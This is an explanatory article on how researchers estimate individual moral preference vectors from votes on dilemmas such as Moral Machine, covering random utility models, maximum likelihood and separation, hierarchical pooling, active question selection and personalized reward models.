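# Estimating individual moral preference vectors from votes and combining them

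## From votes on dilemmas to a vector of moral weights

To estimate a person's moral preferences from votes, researchers show the person pairs of outcomes in a dilemma and record which outcome they pick from each pair. They then fit a statistical model that assigns a weight to each factor that might have affected the choices, such as the ages of the people saved, how many there were, and whether they were obeying the law. These weights make up the person's preference vector. Researchers then combine many people's vectors, usually by averaging, into a single vector meant to represent the whole group. The best-known votes of this kind come from Moral Machine, a website where millions of people have judged accidents involving self-driving cars.

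*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reproduces one of the site's dilemmas, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer.

A statistical model must represent each outcome as a list of numbers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) works through the same dilemma and lists the characters who survive in each outcome. If the person chooses to swerve, subtracting the list for the rejected outcome from the list for swerving gives the difference vector, V.

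| Feature | Swerve (pedestrians live) | Stay (passengers live) | V for a vote to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly men saved | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Elderly women saved | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Men saved | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Women saved | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Boys saved | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Characters saved in all | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A vote to stay would give the same vector with every sign reversed. The last row is zero because three characters survive either way, so this vote gives no information about how much the person cares about the number of survivors.

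The terms "voter" and "record" come from *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019). A voter is a person whose choices serve as data. A record is one vote, consisting of a pair of outcomes and the voter's choice between them.

### Where the idea of voting models came from

Computational social choice studies algorithms for combining individual preferences into a collective decision. Its textbook case is an election, in which voters rank candidates and a voting rule picks the winner. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the decisions a machine faces are very different from an election. An election usually has many voters and a few candidates with no inner structure, while a machine may have to choose among a huge number of options, each a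 combination of features, with only patchy information about what people want.

Later authors credit that paper with first connecting social choice to machine ethics. In it, Greene and colleagues warned that a system which aggregates only preferences may reach outcomes that follow no ethical principle. They asked whether principles could enter the decision as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent or needed separate treatment. They did not propose a vote among models of people's morals.

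Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues made the proposal a year later, in a parenthesis in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They noted that people disagree about which factors are morally relevant, and disagree even more about which matters most. They thought an AI system need not resolve this disagreement. Its builders could adopt the values of one person or group, or they could aggregate, for instance by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote". Critics had objected that a machine trained on human judgments could never be morally better than humans. Conitzer and colleagues replied that it might still do better than any individual, because one person's idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out in the aggregate. But aggregation doesn't correct mistakes that most voters share.

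The votes come from models of people rather than the people themselves, mostly because nobody can poll people in advance on every case. Awad and colleagues count about 25.6 million distinct dilemmas among those their site builds around a particular contrast, such as young against old, and more than 14 billion of the fully random kind. A typical visitor sees 13. A model of the visitor can supply answers for the rest, though these may differ from the visitor's own.

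### The Moral Machine data

The site went online in June 2016. Its makers wanted to collect people's judgments and get the public discussing them, according to *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They wanted to know what people think is best when they are not under pressure, rather than what a panicking driver would do, because engineers can program a car to act on those judgments.

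A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, higher against lower social status, women against men, young against old, fit against unfit, and more characters against fewer. The thirteenth is random. The software also varies who is inside the car, which group the car hits if it stays on course, and what the crossing signals show. Each side has between one and five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a pregnant woman, a criminal, male and female doctors, a dog and a cat. All the characters on the side that isn't spared are certain to die. Visitors can play as many sessions as they like or leave partway through one.

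The 2018 paper on the experiment reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) had used a smaller set of 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, an average of about 14 per voter, or little more than one session.

They describe each outcome by 23 features. Twenty are counts of the character types. One records whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and one records whether they are crossing legally, illegally or with no signal. The last is the total number of characters, which is the sum of the 20 counts. Adding 1 to the weight on every character type and subtracting 1 from the weight on the total therefore leaves every outcome's score unchanged, so no number of votes could distinguish between the two sets of weights.

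Researchers have to choose the features, which limits what they can learn from the votes. Kim and colleagues merge the character types into broader categories, so that the two elderly men and the elderly woman become three units of "old". Noothigattu and colleagues concede that their list of features is contentious. It includes gender and profession, which perhaps should not decide who lives, and leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm.

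The 23 features also leave out whether the car stays or swerves. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a runaway train will kill one innocent person unless somebody diverts it, in which case it will kill a different one. Many people see a large moral difference between letting the first death happen and causing the second. But if two identical men stand in two lanes in front of a car, with no signals, the difference vector is all zeros, and no set of weights can account for a voter who always lets the car run on. The average preference for inaction in the full Moral Machine data is small, about 6 percentage points, but some individuals may still feel strongly about it.

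### Four steps from votes to a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues built a working system with four steps. First, people compare pairs of outcomes, ideally a few dozen pairs each. Second, the system learns a preference vector for each voter by finding the weights that make that voter's choices most probable. Third, it averages all the vectors into one summary model. Fourth, the car applies this model to the outcomes it faces and picks the one that scores highest.

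The third step averages the voters' models in advance, because a car in an emergency has only a split second to act and cannot poll 1.3 million models. The car then has one quick calculation to make. The averaged model has the same mathematical form as a single voter's model, so it represents the whole population as if it were one person with average weights.

The designers meant this as a last resort, for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not dictate an answer. Some of the same researchers also applied the scheme beyond cars, to food donations with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons.

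### Scores, weights and lengths

A preference vector, written β, turns an outcome into a score. Multiply each feature x of the outcome by the voter's weight on it and add up the results:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃

Suppose the only two features are the number of children saved and the number of adults saved, and a voter has β = (0.8, 0.6). Saving two children scores 1.6, saving two adults scores 1.2, and saving three adults scores 1.8. This voter leans towards saving two children over two adults, but three adults over two children.

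People don't vote that consistently, so Noothigattu and colleagues use a random utility model, which adds random noise to each score and assumes the voter picks whichever total is higher. The probability of each choice then depends on the gap between the two scores before noise, which equals the weights applied to the difference vector V. For two children against two adults, V is (2, −2) and the gap is 0.4. With the amount of noise they assume, the voter picks the children about 66% of the time. For three adults against two children, the gap is 0.2 and the voter picks the adults about 58% of the time.

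Two common norms measure the length of a preference vector. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the weights, which gives 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of 0.64 + 0.36, or 1. Vectors with the same ℓ1 norm can have different ℓ2 norms. A voter who cares only about children, with β = (1, 0), and one who splits the same weight evenly, with β = (0.5, 0.5), both have an ℓ1 norm of 1, but their ℓ2 norms are 1 and about 0.71. A cap on the ℓ1 norm therefore limits voters who spread their concern over many features to a smaller ℓ2 norm.

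### Rankings, single votes and principles

A preference vector contains more information than a ranking of outcomes. Doubling the example voter's weights to (1.6, 1.2) leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the chance of a vote for the two children from 66% to 79%. The vector's length measures how large the voter's preferences are relative to the noise. A long vector may belong to someone who cares a great deal or to someone who clicks carefully, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. Unlike a ranking of a fixed list, a vector can also score any outcome that the features can describe.

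A single vote gives far less information. Anyone who gives a child more weight than an adult, whether by a tiny or an enormous margin, would be expected to choose two children over two adults. Because of the noise, a voter with the opposite weights will sometimes make the same choice.

The confusion with moral principles is harder to avoid, partly because Kim and colleagues call the weights themselves "moral principles". A principle in the everyday sense is something a person would state and defend. For example, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving stated in 2017 that, in an unavoidable accident, any distinction based on personal features such as age is prohibited. Among Moral Machine voters, however, Awad and colleagues found that the probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing elderly ones. Yet a voter could agree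 with the German rule and still click to save the boy, because the site requires a choice and has no option for treating people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format of the question produces the apparent preference for inequality. The site's designers collected stated preferences separately, with sliders in an optional survey.

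Some principles cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. Greene and colleagues distinguish soft constraints, which an outcome can satisfy to some degree, from hard ones, which it either satisfies or violates. Weights can only express trade-offs, so they cannot capture a rule against ever sacrificing a child to save any number of adults. If a child has a weight of 0.8 and an adult 0.6, two adults outweigh one child. Raising the child's weight to 60 only increases the number of adults needed to 101.

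The vector is a compact guess about how someone would vote. Its usefulness depends on how well about 14 votes can determine 23 weights, how capping the length of each vector affects the estimates, and what a combined vector can represent when the people behind it disagree. Wang and colleagues cap the length so that a best estimate always exists and no voter can shift the average by more than a known amount, a limit they need to keep individual votes private. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* addresses the last question by examining whether averaging treats a minority fairly and how voters might act strategically to influence the result.

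## Estimating one voter's vector by maximum likelihood

Finding the weights that make a voter's choices most probable requires a formula for the probability of a single vote. Noothigattu and colleagues use one that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927 and the statistician Frederick Mosteller worked on in 1951.

### The probability of one vote

The Thurstone-Mosteller model is a random utility model in which the noisy score of an outcome x, called its utility, is normally distributed with mean β·x and variance 1/2.

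Suppose the voter chose X and rejected Z. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal. Its mean is β·X − β·Z, which equals β·V, and its variance is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The voter chooses X whenever this difference is above zero, so

P(X chosen over Z) = Φ(β·V)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of t. If the two scores are equal, the gap β·V is zero and the vote is a coin toss.

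The noise in each score has variance 1/2 so that the difference between the two scores has variance 1. This choice doesn't restrict the model, because doubling the noise's standard deviation and every weight would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing the noise only sets the unit for the weights. The model needs no constant term, since a number added to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

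### Finding the best weights

The model assumes that a voter's votes are independent of one another once β is fixed. The probability of the whole set is then the product of the single probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood(β) = log Φ(β·V₁) + log Φ(β·V₂) + … + log Φ(β·Vₙ)

The maximum likelihood estimate is the β that maximizes this sum. Every term is negative, and worse predictions give more negative terms. A vote with a gap of +2, which the weights predict well, contributes −0.02. A vote with a gap of 0, where the prediction is a coin toss, contributes −0.69, and a vote with a gap of −2 contributes −3.78. Maximizing the sum can therefore mean predicting many votes slightly worse to avoid getting one badly wrong.

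The function log Φ is concave, meaning its curve bends downwards everywhere. The gap is a weighted sum of the features, so each term of the log-likelihood is also concave in the weights, and so is their sum. The log-likelihood therefore has no lesser peaks where a program that keeps stepping uphill could get stuck, wherever it starts. This makes each fit quick, and Noothigattu and colleagues could run one for each of 1.3 million voters. The guarantee depends on the score being a weighted sum, and they note that a richer formula for utility would need new fitting methods.

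A concave log-likelihood may still have no maximum, because it can keep rising forever while flattening out, as log Φ does. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) gives one set of conditions under which random utility models have concave log-likelihoods and another under which the best-fitting values stay within a bounded region.

### The logistic version

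The other standard model draws the noise from a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right, instead of a normal distribution. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution. This model is called Bradley-Terry for choices between two options and Plackett-Luce when extended to rankings of many options.

| | Thurstone-Mosteller (probit) | Bradley-Terry (logistic) |
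|---|---|---|
| Noise in each utility | Normal | Gumbel |
| Probability of the vote | Φ(β·V) | 1 / (1 + e^(−β·V)) |
| Log-likelihood of the vote | log Φ(β·V) | −log(1 + e^(−β·V)) |
| Probability at a gap of 0.5 | 69% | 62% |
| Probability at a gap of 1 | 84% | 73% |
| Probability at a gap of 2 | 98% | 88% |

The two curves nearly coincide if the logistic weights are about 1.6 or 1.7 times as large, so the lengths of vectors from the two models are not comparable.

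The models differ more on votes that go strongly against the weights. The probit penalty for such a vote grows roughly with the square of the gap, while the logistic penalty grows in proportion to the gap. A gap of −5 in the probit model gives a penalty of about 15, compared with about 8 for the matching logistic gap of −8. A single mistaken click can therefore distort a probit estimate more.

In practice the choice seems to matter little. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried both on the votes of people connected with 412 Food Rescue, setting aside 14% of the votes for testing. The normal version predicted better overall, and they adopted it.

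### What direction and length mean

Suppose the features are the numbers of adults and children saved, and a voter has β = (0.5, 1). Saving one adult instead of one child gives V = (1, −1) and a gap of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the voter makes that choice 31% of the time. Saving three adults instead of one child gives V = (3, −1) and a gap of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the voter makes that choice 69% of the time.

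If the vector is doubled to (1, 2), the voter chooses the three adults 84% of the time instead of 69%, and the single adult 16% of the time instead of 31%, so both choices become more predictable. A choice between two adults and one child stays 50/50 however much the vector is scaled. The direction of β sets the trade-off, here two adults to one child, and its length determines how consistently the voter follows it.

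That consistency need not reflect how strongly the voter cares. Someone who applies a simple rule with little interest in the matter will get a long vector, and someone who agonises over every case will get a short one if their answers change from day to day.

In the food-donation study, one volunteer's rule changed during the voting. She told Lee and colleagues that she had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. When she later had to write her rule down, she decided that size should not matter. Votes in both directions push a weight towards zero, so ambivalence and settled indifference can produce the same estimate.

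Noothigattu and colleagues make a related objection to a kidney-exchange project by Freedman and colleagues (2018), who collected comparisons of eight types of patient from 289 online workers. The project turned the probability of preferring one patient into a weight, then used the weights as if they measured how much society benefits from treating each patient. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, society does not necessarily gain nine times as much from treating the young one, because people can vote almost unanimously when the difference in value is small but obvious.

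### Tests on simulated voters

To check the fitting step, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters whose true vectors they knew. They drew an average weight for each of 10 features at random between −1 and 1, then gave each voter a vector scattered around those averages. Each voter compared random pairs of outcomes, with noise as in the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and the researchers fitted a vector to each voter's choices.

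They then generated 100 sets of five outcomes and found the group's winner in each set twice, once from the true vectors and once from the fitted ones. The winner was the outcome with the highest Borda count, the total points an outcome receives for its place in each ranking. Accuracy is the share of sets in which the two winners matched, averaged over 50 runs. They repeated the test, changing one setting at a time.

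| Features | Voters | Outcomes per set | Accuracy with 30 records per voter | Accuracy with 100 records per voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 40 | 5 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 3 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Picking one of the five outcomes at random would match 20% of the time, so all of these results are good. But they measure agreement on the group's winner, not how close each fitted vector came to the true one. In the row with 40 voters, for example, agreement rose by five percentage points because errors in different voters' vectors partly cancelled. The individual vectors were no more accurate, since each voter still supplied 30 records.

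*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) distinguishes predicting which of two outcomes a person truly prefers from estimating the utilities themselves. A fitted vector can rank most pairs correctly even when its individual weights are far from the true values, especially when two features tend to occur together.

The simulated voters were also unusually easy to learn from. They followed the model exactly, and they went against their own scores in only about one vote in sixteen, because with the settings above a typical gap between two outcomes' scores was about five times the spread of the noise.

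Noothigattu and colleagues could not run this test on the Moral Machine votes, because nobody knows the real voters' true vectors. They say that 14 comparisons per voter may be too few for accurate models. With real people, researchers can test how well a model predicts new votes. Lee and colleagues asked participants for 40 to 50 comparisons on up to eight factors, and 13 people later answered 50 to 100 more. The researchers then tested the models on 50 new comparisons. For the 14 people whose results they list, the fitted model correctly predicted between 56% and 94% of the answers, with an average of 83%.

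Adding powers and products of the original factors as features, up to the fourth degree, made the predictions less accurate with each increase in degree. Some participants did have nonlinear preferences, such as favouring medium-sized organisations, but there were too few votes to estimate the additional weights.

### When no best vector exists

Some sets of votes have no maximum likelihood estimate. Wang and colleagues give an example in which every feature of every difference vector is positive, so the voter always chose the outcome with more of every feature. The best β would have to have positive weights, but then 2β would make every vote more probable than β does, so no β maximizes the likelihood.

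The same thing happens whenever votes are separable, meaning that some preference vector reproduces all of them. For example, a voter might cast two votes, choosing one child over one adult and three adults over one child. The difference vectors are (−1, 1) and (3, −1), again with adults first.

| Weights (adult, child) | Probability of each vote | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 69% | 48% |
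| (1, 2) | 84% | 71% |
| (2, 4) | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| (4, 8) | 99.997% | 99.994% |

Any vector that makes a child worth more than one adult and less than three reproduces both votes, so the votes do not determine a single direction. There is also no best length, because the probability of the votes keeps rising towards 100% as any of these vectors gets longer, but never reaches it.

With few records and many features, votes are almost always separable. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then the equations β·V₁ = 1, β·V₂ = 1 and so on have a common solution. That solution gets every vote right, and scaling it up always raises the likelihood. This holds however the voter chose, because reversing a vote only reverses the sign of its difference vector, which leaves the vectors independent. A session of 13 dilemmas allows 8,192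 patterns of answers, and if the vectors are independent, each pattern has a β that fits it perfectly. The fit would therefore be as perfect for someone who tossed a coin for every answer as for someone with firm principles.

This is expected for a Moral Machine voter who played one session, with 13 records and 23 features. Removing the redundant total still leaves 22 features.

Structured or repeated dilemmas can violate the condition. A voter may save two women over two men in one dilemma and three men over three women in another. If the dilemmas match in every other feature, their difference vectors point in exactly opposite directions and no β can fit both votes. In practice, the software also varies the signals and who is in the car, so another feature can usually account for the switch.

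A voter who contradicts themselves may still have no finite maximum likelihood estimate. Suppose the voter in the table faces the choice between one adult and one child again, and this time saves the adult. No vector now fits all three votes. But weights of (10, 10), which treat an adult and a child alike, give each of the two contradictory votes a probability of 50% and make the choice of three adults over one child practically certain. Weights of (20, 20) give a higher likelihood, and it keeps rising as the two equal weights grow.

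Statisticians call this quasi-complete separation, where some vector gets no vote wrong but leaves some votes tied. The data overlap when every vector other than zero gets at least one vote wrong. Tang and Ye (2019), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate*, state that a maximum likelihood estimate exists in the probit and logistic models if and only if the data overlap. If a voter has fewer records than features, overlap is impossible because some change to the weights always leaves every gap unchanged. The voter then has either no best vector or infinitely many equally good ones.

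### How many votes it takes

Anyone with a voter's records can check for separation before fitting. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, use a linear programme to find weights between −1 and 1 that maximise the sum of the gaps while keeping every gap at zero or above. If only all-zero weights meet these conditions, the votes overlap. For the Moral Machine features, one would first have to remove the redundant total.

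Candès and Sur also worked out how much data makes overlap likely, for large datasets with normally distributed features. They started from Thomas Cover's older result that data labeled by coin toss are almost certainly separable with fewer than two records per feature and almost certainly overlap with more than two. In simulations with 4,000 observations, the boundary between separation and overlap fell almost exactly where their formula predicted. Leaving out the constant term, as voting models do, does not move this boundary. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) notes that the boundary does not depend on how the features are correlated.

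The more consistently voters follow their own weights, the more records they need to supply, and for perfectly consistent voters no number is enough. Tang and Ye extended the formula to the probit model. It gives a little over three records per feature if voters go against their own scores in one vote out of five, and nine or ten if they do so in one out of sixteen, as in the simulations above. With 22 features, that means about 70 votes at the first rate and 210 at the second, compared with 44 for someone who votes by coin toss. At 210 votes, a voter would need to complete about 16 full sessions of Moral Machine.

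These numbers are only a rough guide for real dilemmas, because counts of pedestrians do not follow a bell curve and Tang and Ye warn that the formula may fail for some distributions. The rule about overlap holds however the features are distributed.

The formula also suggests that nearly all the voters in the simulated tests were separable, since each had 30 records for 10 features, or only three records per feature. The accuracy of 84.3% must therefore have come largely from vectors that were not true maxima. Such vectors can still rank outcomes fairly well, because the ranking depends on a vector's direction, and even separable votes can narrow that direction considerably.

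### Where the finite vectors came from

Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless obtained a finite vector for every Moral Machine voter and averaged them all. They do not mention limiting the length of the vectors or using a regulariser (a penalty on large weights). Either of these, or a prior, would have made a finite answer possible. Wang and colleagues later added a limit on vector length, partly for this reason.

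In the later paper, Lee and colleagues learned each participant's vector with standard gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by small steps in the direction that most improves the fit. They mention no regulariser either. If the same method produced the Moral Machine vectors, it would explain why they were finite, because the program stops after a finite number of steps.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studied what this method does in logistic regression when no maximum exists. The vector's direction slowly settles on the one with the largest margin, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a vector of a given length. For the voter with two votes, that is the direction of (1, 2), so the program would report that a child is worth two adults, although the votes allow any ratio between one and three.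 The vector keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling a length reached in a thousand steps takes around a million steps.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that for separable data the vector's direction is the meaningful result, since its length can grow without limit. A program may stop after a fixed number of steps or when the improvement becomes negligible. Ordinary computer arithmetic also limits the length, because it rounds Φ to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 8.3. In each case, the vector's length depends on the stopping rule as well as the votes.

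The starting weights also affect the result, because each step only adds multiples of the voter's own difference vectors. If the program starts with all weights at zero, any combination of weights that the votes don't bear on stays at zero. The voter then appears indifferent to a question they never faced.

This explanation is still an inference for the Moral Machine vectors. Participants in the food-donation study gave many more votes per feature, so separable votes would have been much rarer among them. A method that worked there could still have returned vectors of arbitrary length for people who judged only 13 car accidents.

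## Estimating a vector from very few votes

A voter who plays one session of Moral Machine makes 13 choices, too few to determine a best vector. Kim and colleagues therefore also use other people's votes. They assume that members of a group, such as a country or a culture, have similar moral weights, so the whole group's choices are evidence about each member. Their model is hierarchical, with the group's average one level above the voters' vectors. It is also Bayesian, meaning it starts from a prior (a statement of which weights are plausible before any votes come in) and updates it with the votes.

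### The hierarchical model

The first step reduces the number of weights. Kim and colleagues begin with 24 numbers for each outcome, covering the 20 character types and factors such as crossing on a red light. A grid of zeros and ones converts these into 18 abstract features such as "female", "old" and "doctor". Saving a female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor", so a vote to save her is also evidence about how the voter values male doctors. These features cannot represent a voter who values female doctors more than the sum of the weights on "female" and "doctor".

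The model then describes how the votes arise:

1. The group has a mean, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each weight varies within the group and how the weights vary together.
2. Each voter's β is a random draw from the normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ.
3. The voter chooses between outcomes according to the logistic model.

Fitting works backwards from the votes. By Bayes' rule,

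P(all β, μ, Σ given the votes) ∝ P(votes given all β) × P(all β given μ, Σ) × P(μ) × P(Σ)

Maximum likelihood estimation uses only the first factor on the right. The second factor shrinks as the voters' vectors move away from the group mean, which keeps every estimate finite even when a voter's votes are separable. (A hard limit on the vector's length, covered in a later section, also keeps estimates finite, but without reference to a group.) The last two factors are priors for the group parameters μ and Σ. Kim and colleagues centre the prior for μ on zero, and their prior for Σ mildly favours weak correlations.

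The covariance allows the model to estimate a voter's weight on a feature that appeared in none of their dilemmas. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnant women highly too. Suppose both weights have a standard deviation of 1 within a group and a correlation of 0.8. If a voter's weight on infants is 1 above the group mean, the best guess for their weight on pregnant women rises by 0.8, even if they have never judged a dilemma involving a pregnant woman.

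### How far the group pulls a sparse voter

Suppose every dilemma sets one child against one adult, so that a single weight β decides the vote. The group mean is 1, which means a typical member saves the child 73% of the time. One voter saves the adult every time. The maximum likelihood estimate for this voter runs off to minus infinity, but with the group prior the most probable β is the one that maximises

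−n log(1 + e^β) − (β − 1)² / (2s²)

where n is the number of votes and s is the standard deviation of β within the group. Setting the slope to zero gives

β = 1 − s² × n × P(child), with P(child) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For two votes and s = 1, the solution is β = 0, because 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

| Votes, all for the adult | β in a varied group (s = 1) | Predicted chance of saving the child | β in a uniform group (s = 0.5) | Predicted chance of saving the child |
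|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.67 | 66% |
| 8 | −1.06 | 26% | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | −2.14 | 10% | −1.01 | 27% |

Statisticians call this pull towards the mean "shrinkage". It weakens as votes accumulate, but in the uniform group a voter who has saved the adult eight times out of eight is still estimated to be undecided.

The strength of the pull depends on s, which the program also has to estimate from the votes. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) examines how much one or two votes per person can reveal about the variety of vectors in a very large population. If the population consists of two equal camps with exactly opposite vectors, every question splits it 50/50. The same happens if the vectors point evenly in all directions, so one vote per person cannot distinguish these two populations. Ge and colleagues proved that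 one vote each is enough to find the average vector, and that two votes each are enough to recover the whole distribution, provided researchers can ask about any trade-off. Two votes still leave any one person's vector almost entirely undetermined.

Each vote could also carry more information. Ge and colleagues show that one question per person suffices if people answer only when their preference is strong. Response times might also add information. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American voters, Kim and colleagues found that people decided faster when the fitted model put the probability of a choice far from 50%. They suggest including response times in the estimate, since a quick choice may indicate a large gap between the two scores.

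### Testing the model on new votes

To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew 10,000 Moral Machine respondents at random and kept the first 13 judgments of each. They fitted the model to a respondent's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. They repeated this with samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 respondents, treating each sample as one group, and compared the model with three simpler ones.

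| Model | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Original characters and factors | One vector for everybody |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | One vector for everybody |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | A separate vector for each person, learned from that person's votes alone |
| Hierarchical model | 18 abstract features | A separate vector for each person, tied to the group |

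The gap between the first two benchmarks measures the gain from abstract features. The hierarchical model's lead over Benchmark 2 measures the gain from giving people their own weights, and its lead over Benchmark 3 measures the gain from using other people's votes. As expected, Benchmark 3 did not improve with larger samples, because it doesn't use other people's votes. The other three models improved, and the hierarchical model did so consistently. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves without stating the percentages, so the gains are hard to quantify.

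Benchmark 3 also has a normal prior, but a fixed one, so its worse performance shows the value of learning the prior from other voters. No benchmark separates the contribution of the group mean from that of the covariance. The samples were random users of the website rather than people from the same country, so the test supports pooling strangers' votes but offers no evidence that countries or cultures are the right groups to pool.

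### What pooling costs dissenters

Pooling can raise average accuracy while making the estimates worse for people who differ from their group. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a study of kidney allocation, suggests how unevenly pooling might affect people. In its first experiment, the models of two different participants chose the same patient in 75% of cases on average, compared with 81% for two models of the same participant. So for a typical participant, another person's model is nearly as good as their own. But agreement between participants ranged from 95% down to 52%, which is little better than chance.

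Even plentiful data may not reveal this drawback. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) used kidney-allocation choices from people who had each given at least 300 responses. With the best-performing method, separate models for 30 people predicted 91.9% of choices, and one model for the whole group predicted 91.5%. In a second dataset of 80 people, the group model predicted 90.9% and the individual models 89.9%. These averages could hide a few participants whose choices the group model predicts badly. The inputs also included details such as location and response time, which may have helped the group model distinguish between participants.

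The choice of group can matter as much as the votes. For example, the voter who saved the adult twice might be in a group where s is 1. If the group mean is 1, the model gives this voter a 50% chance of saving the child next time, but if the mean is −1, the chance is 20%. A person might belong to one of these groups by nationality and the other by age, so the prediction would depend on which group the researcher chose. The model also assumes that preferences within a group follow a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If the group is divided into two camps, this assumption pulls the estimates for voters with few votes towards a middle position that few of them hold.

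### Choosing the next question

Researchers can also learn more from each vote by choosing the questions carefully. In active elicitation, a program chooses each new pair of outcomes based on the voter's earlier answers. Suppose the voter whose two votes put a child's worth between one and three adults answers without error. Asking this voter about four adults and one child would add no information, because every vector still possible predicts the same answer. Asking about two adults and one child cuts the range in half. If the voter picks the adults, a child is worth less than two of them, and the next question might set three adults against two children.

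With more features, the range becomes a region in many dimensions, and each answer rules out part of it. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) first narrowed the region this way to learn how people weigh the goals of the US heart transplant system, such as equity and fewer deaths on the waiting list. They then switched to a second procedure that is certain to converge on the person's weights if the answers contain no errors. Participants needed about 40 questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, but none predicted choices more accurately than the linear weights did.

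Zilberstein and colleagues prove that even with well-chosen questions, the number needed must grow at least in proportion to the number of features multiplied by the logarithm of the desired precision, so each halving of the permitted error raises this minimum by an amount proportional to the number of features. If scores are not assumed to be weighted sums, the number needed can grow exponentially.

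Active elicitation relies heavily on early answers, which is risky if people are still making up their minds. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), using simulated voters who answered up to 50 questions. Two active methods beat random questions when the voter's weights stayed fixed. The researchers then changed the weights partway through. With five features, the better active method, a Bayesian one, usually overtook random questions again. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.

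The Bayesian method's advantage also depended on the type of noise. It persisted when Keswani and colleagues added noise to the scores, as random utility models do, but disappeared at almost every noise level when the weights themselves fluctuated from one question to the next. Active questions also helped little when the voter followed if-then rules that no weighted sum could reproduce, or used many features that the program didn't account for. These simulations show when active elicitation could fail, but not how often real voters behave in these ways.

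### Short vectors over shared reward functions

Developers who want to tailor chatbots to individuals also have few votes per person. People compare pairs of answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to score answers the way people do. Three papers proposed nearly the same method in 2025: *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues), *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues). Each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of a few reward functions that everybody shares. These functions replace the researchers' list of features, and the program learns them from many people's votes. It then holds them fixed, so it has only a short β to estimate for a new person. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit in using more than six functions.

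| Study | Comparisons per new person | Whose preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 9 | Simulated users built from ten reward models |
| Bose and colleagues | 50 | 20 workers comparing summaries of Reddit posts |
| Bose and colleagues | About 4 | 643 people rating chatbot answers in a dataset called PRISM |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 5 to 20 | Users simulated by language models |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 15 | 28 volunteers comparing chatbot answers |
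| Barreto and colleagues | 10 to 50 | Artificial raters, and reward models standing in for people |

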